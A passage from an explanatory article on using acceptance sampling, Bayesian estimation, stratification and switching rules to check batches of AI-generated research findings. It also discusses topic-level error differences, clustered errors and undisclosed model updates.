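Barnett also resolves an apparent conflict with the hypergeometric formula, which treats the number of wrong findings in the batch as fixed. If a batch contains exactly 40 wrong findings, a clean sample leaves all 40 in the remainder and a sample with 8 failures leaves 32, so a worse sample means a better remainder. This dependence holds only for a given total. In practice the laboratory doesn't know the total, and under a steady error rate, chance variation in the total exactly cancels the effect.

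The laboratory can learn the error rate common to all batches, if it doesn't already know it. Suppose it has checked 38 findings in each of ten batches, and 38 of the 380 replications failed. By chance alone, some batches will have had one or two failures and others six or seven. If the underlying rate is the same throughout, the best estimate of the error rate among unchecked findings is about 10% in every batch, including those the plan rejected. The laboratory should pool its results and judge the system instead of judging each batch separately.

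### When batches differ

Sampling can sort batches whose underlying error rates differ, as in the earlier mixture of batches with error rates of 5% and 20%. Each failure in a sample makes it more likely that the batch has the 20% rate. The table compares this mixture, which has an overall error rate of 12.5%, with a system in which every batch has a 12.5% error rate.

| Failures among 38 checks | Chance that the batch is the worse kind | Expected error rate of unchecked findings, mixed batches | Expected error rate of unchecked findings, steady system |
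|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 3% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 43% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 78% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 94% | 19.2% | 12.5% |

The plan accepts a batch whether its sample contains 4 failures or none, although the unchecked findings are more than twice as likely to be wrong when there are 4. A laboratory should therefore record the number of failures along with the acceptance.

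Acceptance sampling helps only when error rates differ fairly widely between batches. If half the batches had an error rate of 9% and half 11%, the plan would accept 75% of the better ones and 59% of the worse ones. About 9.9% of the unchecked findings in accepted batches would then be wrong, compared with 10% overall. The laboratory would have run 38 replications per batch and done almost no better than with a steady system.

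The frequency of bad batches also matters. If only one batch in 20 has the 20% error rate, a batch with 5 failures still has an 84% chance of being good, and 46% of all rejected batches are good. The plan can still be worth having as protection against an occasional very bad batch, which an AI system might produce if, for example, a data source changes its format without notice. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, likewise explains the limits built into the classical plans as protection against outliers.

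### Checking everything or nothing

If samples can't sort the batches from a steady process, the inspector might as well treat every item alike. Deming's all-or-none rule says which way to treat them. Let k₁ be the cost of checking one item and k₂ the cost of letting a defective one through. Checking a finding costs k₁, and leaving it unchecked costs p × k₂ on average, so

check nothing if p < k₁/k₂, and check everything if p > k₁/k₂

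*Out of the Crisis* applies this to a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it received. A test cost 30 cents and replacing a bad circuit later cost a hundred times as much, so the break-even error rate was 1%. Only about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad, so the tests wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, which added up to almost 10% of the manufacturing cost of a set with 60 circuits. In a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even rate was one in 2,000. At least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so it was cheaper for the bank to check them all.

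Suppose a replication costs the laboratory $2,000 and a false finding that gets through wastes $20,000 of later work. The break-even error rate is then 10%. For the next table, suppose also that the laboratory can pay for any number of replications and that, under the sampling plan, it replicates every finding in a rejected batch.

| True error rate | Check nothing | Check all 400 | Use the 38-check plan |
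|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400,000 | $800,000 | $452,000 |
| 10% | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 20% | $1,600,000 | $800,000 | $872,000 |

Deming's rule implies that the plan is never the cheapest choice for a known error rate, but its cost is never far from the lowest. That makes it useful to a laboratory that doesn't know the rate. If rates of 5% and 20% seem equally likely, checking nothing costs $1,000,000 on average, checking everything costs $800,000 and the plan costs $662,000. Knowing the rate in advance would reduce the average only to $600,000.

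Deming would not have disputed this, since he writes that people who are in ignorance should not take "no inspection" as a rule. He expected the buyer and supplier to know the rate from control charts, which plot the results of small routine samples over time. A new AI system has no such history, so sampling its first batches makes sense even if its error rate is steady. The results help show whether that rate is above or below 10%. After several batches the laboratory would have a good idea which, and if the rate was steady, it would have little reason to keep deciding batch by batch. It would still need some checks to notice a change.

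The rule also fails when quality swings unpredictably across the break-even point, which Deming calls a state of chaos. The quality of a sample is then correlated with the quality of the remainder, and he recommends rules that his student Joyce Orsini developed. When k₂ is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, the inspector tests 200 items, accepts the rest if none fail, and checks every item otherwise. This suits parts that are almost always good. For findings with a 5% error rate, the chance that 200 in a row would pass is less than one in 25,000, so the laboratory would replicate nearly every batch in full.

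Deming also assumes that a bad part always makes the assembly fail a later test, so the factory learns of the defect and pays for the repair. A false finding may never be discovered, or it may mislead people outside the laboratory whose losses nobody adds up. Deming found the cost of a dissatisfied customer impossible to estimate, and the cost of a false finding in the literature is probably no easier to estimate.

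Checks also miss some errors. Deming thought that people checking service transactions might find only half the mistakes, or two thirds at best. If a replication detects two thirds of false findings, it prevents only two thirds of the loss, so the break-even rate in the example rises from 10% to 15%.

Finally, k₂ differs from one finding to the next. If a result will decide whether to start a $1 million trial, its break-even error rate is 0.2%, and the laboratory should replicate it under almost any estimate of the system's quality. A finding that nobody intends to use may never be worth replicating. With only 40 replications available, the laboratory would do well to reserve some for the findings with the most at stake. It should exclude those replications from its estimate of the system's error rate, since the findings were not chosen at random.

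### The chance that an unchecked finding is wrong

To estimate the risk in a single unchecked finding, the laboratory can treat the error rate as uncertain. This Bayesian approach starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the checks, and updates it with their results. *The Frequency Distribution of the Unknown Mean of a Sampled Universe*, published after Dodge and Romig's 1929 article in the same journal, already argued for combining earlier knowledge with a sample in this way.

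The simplest prior is uniform, with every error rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. The probability of 2 failures and 36 successes is proportional to p² × (1 − p)³⁶, and averaging p with these weights gives

(r + 1) / (n + 2) = 3/40 = 7.5%

This average is higher than the 5.3% of replications that failed, because a uniform prior has the same effect on it as one extra failure and one extra success. The calculation also gives a 69% probability that the true error rate is above 5%, a 24% probability that it is above 10%, and a 1% probability that it is above 20%. The laboratory has good evidence that the system's error rate is below the rejectable rate, but not that it meets the acceptable one.

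With so few failures, the prior noticeably changes the estimate. A prior equivalent to 20 earlier checks with one failure gives 5.2%, while one with four failures in 20 gives 10.3%. A laboratory that reports such a figure should state its prior and preferably show the result under a more pessimistic one.

On the uniform prior, the laboratory should expect about 27 wrong findings among the 362 it didn't check, with a standard deviation of about 16. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the error rate. This is consistent with Mood's result, which applies when the rate is fixed and known. When the rate is unknown, failures in the sample change what the laboratory should expect of both the remainder and the system's other batches.

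The 7.5% is also the probability that an unchecked finding is wrong, but only if the findings are exchangeable. Findings are exchangeable for a laboratory if swapping any two would not change the probabilities it assigns. The laboratory may believe that some are wrong, but it has no reason to suspect one more than another. The calculation above relies on this because it uses only the number of failures, not which findings failed. Deming criticized means and variances for a similar reason, since they stay the same when two observations change places and so hide whatever the order of the data could have shown.

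Because the sample was random, 7.5% is a fair estimate of the risk that a finding picked at random from the 362 unchecked ones is wrong, even if some are obviously shakier than others. But researchers don't choose which findings to build on at random. Suppose 10% of the findings are surprising and 30% of those are wrong, while only 5% of the unsurprising ones are wrong. The overall error rate is 7.5%, but a researcher who picks a surprising finding because it would make a better project faces a 30% risk, four times the overall rate.

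Findings may also fail to be exchangeable if they cover different topics or share a source of error. Suppose one of the two replications failed because the original finding relied on a corrupted dataset, and ten unchecked findings use the same dataset. Those ten are now much more suspect than the other 352, and the laboratory should check them directly.

### The predictive value of a pass

The consumer's risk is the probability that a bad batch passes. The probability that a passed batch is bad also depends on how common bad batches are. The laboratory's plan accepts about 10% of batches with a 20% error rate. If half of all batches are that bad and the rest have a 5% error rate, about 9% of accepted batches are bad. If nine out of ten are that bad, the share rises to 48%.

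Bańka and Chudziak call the probability that a document is reliable, given that it passed, its predictive value of pass, or PVP. Let g be the share of documents that are reliable before any checks. An unreliable document with D false claims among N passes n random checks with probability

q = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

which is the hypergeometric formula with no failures allowed. Every reliable document passes, so by Bayes' rule

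PVP = g / (g + (1 − g) × q)

If the document grows while D and n stay the same, each false claim is less likely to be sampled. This raises q and lowers the PVP.

To test the model, they built documents from FEVEROUS, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled using text and tables. They made 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents for each setting and simulated 20 audits of each document. With g at 50%, two false claims and five checks, the share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94% between 10 and 80 claims, but the PVP fell from 0.82 to 0.53, so a reader would learn less from each pass. FEVER, a similar benchmark based on text alone, gave almost the same figures.

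The PVP rose slowly with more checks. For 80 claims with five false ones, going from 3 checks to 10 raised it from 0.550 to 0.667. With two false claims, a reader would have to check 5 of 10 claims or 40 of 80 to reach a PVP of 0.8, and 7 of 10 or 53 of 80 to reach 0.9.

The simulation draws claims at random and looks up their labels, which is exactly the process the formula describes, so the wording of the claims doesn't affect the result. The agreement between the runs and the formula therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that real AI documents contain a fixed number of errors regardless of length.

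The standard of reliability matters even more, because a single wrong finding can break it. If a batch of 400 had either no wrong findings or two, and the laboratory thought these equally likely, 38 successful replications would raise its confidence that there were none only from 50% to 55%. But a batch with two wrong findings has an error rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the laboratory's acceptable rate.

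When the share of false claims stayed at about a fifth as the document grew, the PVP was still 0.76 at 80 claims. By the researchers' formula, it could never fall below 0.75 with five checks, however long the document. Size also makes little difference under the laboratory's own plan. If half of all batches have a 5% error rate and half have 20%, a batch of 400 that passes is 92% likely to be one of the better ones, and a batch of 40,000 that passes is 91% likely to be. Size is therefore a minor problem for a laboratory that accepts a low error rate, but a serious one for a reader who can't tolerate a single error, such as a doctor following a treatment protocol.

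A producer can lower a batch's error rate by padding the batch with true claims. Suppose a system delivers 100 new findings, of which 20 are wrong. The 38-check plan would accept this batch about 5% of the time. If the operator adds 300 facts from textbooks, the error rate falls to 20 in 400, or 5%, and the plan accepts the batch 97% of the time, even though one in five of the new findings is still wrong.

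Bańka and Chudziak suggest checking more claims in longer documents or limiting document length. A laboratory buying research findings can also decide beforehand which claims count. If its rules exclude anything already in the literature, it can remove the 300 textbook facts before drawing the sample, so the padding will have no effect.

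## When error rates differ between topics

Suppose the laboratory's 400 findings cover two topics. The system produced 320 findings in genetics, of which 8 are wrong, and 80 in ecology, of which 32 are wrong. The error rate is 2.5% in genetics, 40% in ecology and 10% in the whole batch.

A simple random sample still estimates the overall 10% without bias. Every finding has the same chance of selection, 38 in 400, so the sample contains 40 × 38/400 = 3.8 wrong findings on average, which is 10% of 38. Neither this calculation nor the hypergeometric formula depends on topic, so the plan has the same operating characteristic curve whether most of the 40 wrong findings are in ecology or the two topics are equally bad. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) recommends random sampling of AI output because the estimate needs no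 assumption about how the errors are distributed if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection.

### What the overall rate hides

The 38-check plan accepts this batch about 67% of the time, as it does any batch of 400 with 40 wrong findings. An ecologist who then relies on the ecology findings faces a 40% error rate, twice the rate the laboratory meant to reject. The same problem has occurred in health surveys of districts where some villages do much worse than others.

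The sample is also too small to measure the error rate in ecology. It contains about 8 ecology findings on average, and usually between 3 and 12. If 3 out of 8 fail, a 95% confidence interval for the ecology error rate runs from 9% to 76%.

Even when a batch passes, the laboratory can learn from which topics the failures are in. Suppose a batch passes with four failures, 3 among 8 ecology findings and 1 among 30 genetics findings. If the two topics had the same error rate, at least three of the four failures would be in ecology only about 2.4% of the time. This is a good reason to check more ecology findings before anyone uses them. The evidence would be weaker if the laboratory had picked ecology as the worst of twenty topics, since at least one topic was likely to look bad by chance.

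Some AI output is as uneven as this example. For *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 language models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked whether the papers existed. The best model, a 2025 version of DeepSeek, made up 14% of its references overall, but 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, and suggests that models invent fewer references where their training data covers more of the literature. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 4 of 68 references on depression and 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder.

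These rates of invented references can't substitute for a research system's error rates, because an invented reference is a different kind of error from a false finding, and newer models may do better. But they make it risky to assume that a system is equally reliable on every topic. Accuracy can also depend on the type of claim. The AI research system Kosmos, for example, was more accurate on some types of statement than on others.

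### When the mix of topics changes

The overall error rate also depends on how much of the batch comes from each topic. In the next table, the error rates stay at 2.5% in genetics and 40% in ecology, and only the share of ecology findings in a batch of 400 changes.

| Share of ecology findings | Overall error rate | Chance that the 38-check plan accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.25% | 92% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
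| 50% | 21.25% | 6% |

The system is equally good in every row. If its users became more interested in ecology and ecology's share grew from a fifth to a half, the laboratory would start rejecting nearly every batch and might wrongly blame the latest software update.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the error rate doubles to 5% in genetics and rises to 50% in ecology, while ecology's share of the output falls to 5%. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 7.25%, even though the system has become worse at both topics. An operator could deliberately lower the overall rate this way, by running more genetics questions instead of padding the batch with textbook facts.

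The laboratory can protect itself by recording a separate error rate for each topic and weighting the rates by the mix of topics it expects in future. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses such weights, called an operational profile, to calculate a model's overall reliability from its reliability in each domain. Different users can then apply different weights to the same results. The 10% is correct for somebody who uses findings in the same mix of topics as the batch, but the ecologist should give ecology a weight of 100%.

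### Errors that come in clusters

Even within one topic, errors may occur in groups. For example, all ten findings from one run of the system might use the same corrupted dataset or faulty script. In mathematics, several results can depend on one faulty lemma or contain the same mistake. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts, for instance, shared a sign error.

These clusters matter if the laboratory tries to save money by replicating about ten findings from each of four randomly chosen runs, so it only has to prepare four datasets. Ten findings from one run provide less information than ten from different runs, because the result of the first check partly predicts the results of the other nine.

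To see how much less, score each wrong finding as 1 and each true one as 0. The variance of one score is p × (1 − p), which we can call σ². If the n scores are independent, the variance of their total is nσ². Now suppose that any two findings from the same run have a correlation of ρ. Each such pair adds 2ρσ² to the variance. With m checked findings per run, every finding belongs to m − 1 pairs, which makes n(m − 1)/2 pairs altogether. The variance of the total is then

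nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ² = nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1965 work by Leslie Kish on survey sampling, and adds that the average number per cluster is a reasonable value for m if the clusters differ in size. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent checks that would give the same precision.

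With ten checked findings per run and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The laboratory's 38 checks then carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and its confidence intervals should be nearly twice as wide. A correlation of 0.3 would arise, for example, if 27% of runs had an error rate of 37% and the others had no errors at all, which gives an overall error rate of 10%.

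Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this correlation for the findings of AI research systems. The closest evidence comes from tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors (the typical size of sampling error) with and without allowing for clusters. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for this repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. The standard error tripled on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, but grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which collected 20 AI answers to each prompt, found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore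 plausible for research findings, but a laboratory would have to measure the correlation in its own findings.

The effective sample size describes variance and doesn't give exact acceptance probabilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets each cluster have its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, with four runs and a correlation of 0.3, the 38-check plan has a producer's risk of about 15% rather than 4%, and a consumer's risk of about 29% rather than 10%. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) similarly warns that ignoring the correlation between successive samples in construction quality tests can make acceptance probabilities too optimistic.

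The laboratory needs more runs, because checking more findings from the same four would hardly help. As the number of findings per run grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of runs divided by the correlation, here 4/0.3, or about 13. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the equivalent point about rankings of AI agents, that adding tasks averages out differences between tasks but not differences between benchmarks, which requires adding benchmarks.

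### When clusters affect the verdict

If the laboratory draws its 38 findings at random from all 400, every possible sample is equally likely, so the hypergeometric formula is still exact and clusters make no difference to the verdict on the batch. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for a correction depends on how the researcher drew the sample, and that correlations in the data can't settle the question. They simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters and drew about 1% of the units at random to estimate the average effect of a treatment. The uncorrected standard error of 0.004 was right, but the usual correction for clusters raised it to 0.100.

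The correction is needed when a researcher first picks a few clusters, samples only from those, and wants to draw conclusions that cover the other clusters too. A laboratory that picks four runs out of forty therefore needs it, even if it only wants to judge the batch.

It also applies to any judgment about the system, because the runs in the batch are only a few of those the system could produce. Miller corrects for clusters because he treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen set. Suppose all 400 findings came from four runs of 100 findings each. A random sample of 38 contains nine or ten from each run, so the design effect for the system's error rate is again about 3.7. Even replicating all 400 findings would give the laboratory no more information about the system than 13 independent checks.

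If the same 400 findings came from 40 runs of ten, most of the 38 checks would fall in different runs. The design effect would be only about 1.25, and the sample would give about as much information about the system as 30 independent checks. A laboratory that wants to evaluate a system should therefore ask for many short runs on different datasets.

### A separate plan for each topic

The most direct way to protect the ecologist is to treat each topic as its own batch. With 38 checks in each topic, the laboratory would almost certainly accept the genetics batch and reject the ecology batch. This takes 76 replications, nearly twice the laboratory's budget. The exact formula reduces the total slightly because the topics are smaller than the original batch. It requires 37 checks with 4 failures allowed for 320 findings, and 29 checks with 3 failures allowed for 80.

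The number of checks grows quickly with the number of topics. If the 400 findings covered ten topics equally, 38 checks per topic would mean replicating 380 of them. The smallest plan that meets both risk limits still checks 21 findings out of each 40, or 210 in total. Judging each topic separately also produces more false alarms. If ten large topics all had an error rate of exactly 5%, at least one would fail the 38-check plan about a third of the time.

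The laboratory could stay within its budget by applying the 11-check plan, which allows no failures, to each of its two topics separately. This would take 22 replications and accept the ecology findings less than 1% of the time. But it would also reject the genetics findings about 24% of the time, although only 2.5% of them are wrong. If the laboratory mostly wants to avoid topics with error rates as high as ecology's, this may still be better than using 38 replications on the mixed batch.

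### Stratified samples

If the laboratory can't check enough findings to reach a verdict on each topic, it can still control how many it checks from each. In a stratified sample, the laboratory divides the findings into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. The table compares four ways of choosing 38 findings from the example batch, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | Genetics checks | Ecology checks | Standard error, whole batch | Standard error, ecology |
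|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 30 | about 8 | 4.6 | about 18 |
| In proportion to topic size | 30 | 8 | 4.0 | 17 |
| Neyman allocation | 21 | 17 | 3.4 | 11 |
| Equal numbers | 19 | 19 | 3.4 | 10 |

Proportional allocation requires no extra replications and removes the risk of drawing only three ecology findings by chance. Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, makes the estimate for the whole batch as precise as possible. It assigns checks to each topic in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, √(p × (1 − p)). Ecology gets more checks than under proportional allocation because its results are much less predictable than those in genetics.

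Equal numbers work well here only because the smaller topic is also the more variable one. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers on a large multiple-choice test by the model's reported confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8. Equal allocation did badly because it used many checks on groups with few answers.

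A laboratory that checks a larger share of the findings in one topic must correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose it uses the Neyman allocation, and 1 genetics finding and 7 ecology findings fail. The raw failure rate is 8 in 38, or 21%. But each genetics check represents 320/21 = 15.2 findings, and each ecology check represents 80/17 = 4.7. The weighted estimate is 15.2 + 7 × 4.7, or about 48 wrong findings in the batch of 400, which is 12%. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each result by its probability of selection. The rule that allows four failures no longer applies, because it counts every failure equally. The laboratory would have to set a limit on the weighted rate and recalculate the two risks.

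Checking more findings doesn't remove the bias if the laboratory doesn't apply the weights. Kawano and colleagues showed this with PRISM, a collection of 68,371 AI responses that users had rated. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others and analysed them as if the sample were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

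Neyman allocation also requires the laboratory to know the error rates before it has checked anything. It could use the first few results to allocate the remaining checks, and *TS-Neyman* proposes an algorithm that does this while still exploring topics whose variability is uncertain. It could also guess the rates from a cheaper source. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a smaller model answer each question ten times and treats disagreement between its answers as a sign of difficulty. But bad guesses can lead the rule to give too few checks to a group with considerable variability. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) both describe such cases.

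Using different sampling rates may only modestly reduce the number of human reviews needed for the overall estimate, even when the guesses are good. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a reduction of at most 12.9% in one two-group design. Learning more about the ecology findings is a better reason for the laboratory to oversample them.

### Borrowing strength between topics

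With many topics and few checks in each, the laboratory can use results from some topics to improve its estimates for others. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. In the Fay–Herriot model, a standard version that Kawano and colleagues build on, the estimate for a topic is

γ × (the topic's own failure rate) + (1 − γ) × (the rate predicted from all topics)

where γ = σ² / (σ² + d). Here σ² is the variance of true error rates between topics, and d is the sampling variance of the topic's own failure rate. A topic with many checks has a small d and mostly keeps its own rate. The model pulls a topic with few checks towards the prediction, which in the simplest case is the average over all topics.

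Suppose the true error rate for ecology findings is 40%, 3 of 8 sampled findings fail (37.5%), and the average rate over many topics is 10%. The sampling variance is about 0.375 × 0.625/8 = 0.029. If the laboratory believes that topics typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points, σ² is 0.0025 and the model estimates an ecology error rate of about 12%. If the laboratory believes the typical difference is 20 points, the estimate is about 26%. Both estimates are too low, and the first would reassure the ecologist despite a serious problem.

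Borrowing reduces error on average across topics, but partly by making unusual topics look more ordinary. It assumes that the true rates come from a common distribution, so the topics are exchangeable apart from any differences the model includes. Kawano and colleagues also note that the model treats each topic's failure rate as roughly normally distributed. This approximation is least accurate in topics with few checks, where the estimate depends most on borrowing. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) avoids it by using a beta-binomial model of the counts, but still assumes a common distribution.

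Cancer researchers have the same difficulty with basket trials, which test one drug on patients with different types of tumour that share a mutation. Groups in the SUMMIT trial ranged from 4 to 26 patients. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* warns that when the drug's effect differs between tumours, pooling everyone gives a biased result that mostly reflects the largest groups. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, explain that a compromise, partial borrowing of information between groups, can improve precision in small groups but can also bias estimates and lead to more false conclusions.

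Kawano and colleagues tested how much borrowing information across tasks improves estimates when the true accuracy is known. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from 932 checked answers, about 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when each estimate used only the results for its own type of task. Pulling the estimates towards a common average barely reduced the error. It fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also grouped related tasks and used data on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. So most of the benefit came from knowing in advance which tasks were hard. A laboratory could look for similar information in each field's past replication rates, but may find none for a new kind of research system.

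A more cautious approach is to share only information about how to measure errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes a method that uses results from many tasks to make better use of automatic scores, but whose conclusions remain valid even if the tasks have little in common. This protects an unusual topic better, provided some of that topic's own findings are checked.

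### Topics with no checks

A new topic has no results of its own, so its error rate has to be estimated entirely from other topics. Suppose the laboratory knows the exact error rates in k topics and has no reason to think the next one is different in kind. The new topic then has a 1 in (k + 1) chance of having the highest error rate so far. If the laboratory knows only genetics and ecology, that chance is one in three, and even a high error rate in ecology doesn't limit how high the next topic's could be. The laboratory would need to know the rates in 19 topics before the chance fell to 5%.

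This is optimistic, because people often use a system on a new topic precisely because it differs from the old ones. The laboratory also can't estimate the variance between topics well from only a handful of them, and it needs that estimate. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) analyses a test with four broad domains and treats them as fixed, which avoids estimating a distribution of domains from four examples but limits the analysis to those four. Kawano and colleagues say their model can produce an estimate for an unchecked topic if it has other information about that topic, but they consider it an open question when such an estimate is reliable.

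A method that learns to detect false claims in one topic may not work in another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect false answers from the internal activity of five small language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. Larger models might behave differently, but a laboratory shouldn't assume a risk score that works in genetics will also find false claims in ecology.

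A batch can also appear to pass when one of its topics has not been checked. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes an AI system that collects facts about plants and animals. The paper's first author rated 50 facts from a planned sample of 400 and accepted all 50. These covered toxicity to pets and to humans, but not the project's other two high-risk categories, physical hazards and legal protection under the wildlife trade treaty CITES, so the perfect score provides no direct evidence about those two. The researchers describe the ratings as preliminary and published the unrated rows so that others can check them. Before accepting a batch, a laboratory should count the checks in each topic and hold back any topic that has none until it has checked a sample from it.

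## When the error rate changes over time

The laboratory's 38 replications tested findings that the system produced at a particular time. By the time the next 400 findings arrive, the system may have changed in ways that alter its error rate.

### What can change

An AI research system combines a language model with prompts, tools and data sources, and a change to any of these can alter the error rate. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) classifies the changes companies make to hosted models after release. Some affect the model itself, such as further training, or quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Others affect the software around it, including the system prompt, search tools, safety filters and the routing of requests between models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds changes on the customer's side, such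 as new prompt templates or updates to the documents the system retrieves information from. Even if the system stays the same, the error rate can change when users start asking different questions, as when ecology's share of the batch grew.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name deepseek-chat covered ten successive releases over nineteen months. All nine model developers they examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on a fixed one. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests.

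*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often hosted models change. The researchers queried 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the models assigned to a single word or word fragment. They concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread. They detected 9 changes across 14 services at one provider, Fireworks, or about 2.2 per service per year. The method can detect changes that may not affect accuracy, so the count may include changes that did not make a model worse.

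Other researchers have measured changes in model behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also describes a more recent test of ChatGPT-5, which Kirgis and colleagues ran twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second run, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

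Even a dated version of a model may not behave the same way over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. The effect under study averaged 1.176 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in eight runs in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is only one case.

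Nobody appears to have published repeated measurements of the error rate in an AI research system's findings. Evidence on language models shows that the laboratory can't assume the rate is constant, but it doesn't show how much the rate is likely to change.

### How long a bad change can go unnoticed

Suppose the system's error rate rises from 5% to 10% and stays there. The 38-check plan rejects 33% of batches at the new rate, so the laboratory will wait about three batches, on average, for its first rejection. By then the system will have produced about 1,200 findings at twice the old error rate. There is a 30% chance that the first three batches all pass and a 13% chance that the first five do.

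A single rejection is weak evidence that the error rate has changed, because the plan rejects about one batch in 25 even at the old rate of 5%. A large increase is much easier to notice. If the error rate rises to 20%, the average wait for a rejection is only 1.1 batches.

Under the plan, the laboratory judges each batch without using results from earlier batches. If every sample contained four failures, every batch would pass, although more than 10% of the replications had failed. The laboratory can notice a pattern like this only by combining results from several batches.

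### Switching rules

Industrial standards handle changing error rates with rules for making inspection stricter or more lenient. In ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of ISO 2859-1, these rules are meant to protect the consumer when quality deteriorates and to reward consistently good producers with cheaper inspection. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reports that the 2003 edition of the American counterpart, ANSI Z1.4, reaffirmed in 2018, is still current and that a revision will follow the new ISO text.

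The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the following conditions:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened to no further sampling | 5 batches fail while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | Switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch fails |

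Tightened inspection usually allows fewer failures for the same number of checks. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that the switching score starts at zero. Under a plan like the laboratory's, a batch that passes comfortably adds three points, and any other result resets the score to zero. The laboratory would need ten such batches in a row, or 4,000 findings in all, before it could reduce its checks.

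Suppose the laboratory allows four failures in 38 checks under normal inspection and three under tightened inspection. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a formula for the long-run chance of acceptance when an inspector alternates between two plans by these rules. Let P be the chance that a batch passes under normal inspection and T the chance under tightened inspection. The average number of batches in each period of normal inspection is

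a = (2 − P⁴) / [(1 − P) × (1 − P⁴)]

and the average number in each period of tightened inspection is

b = (1 − T⁵) / [(1 − T) × T⁵]

The long-run chance of acceptance is (aP + bT)/(a + b). For a good system with an error rate of 5%, switching hardly changes this chance, and about 96% of batches still pass. At an error rate of 10%, switching lowers it from 67% to 48%, which gives the laboratory extra protection without more replications per batch.

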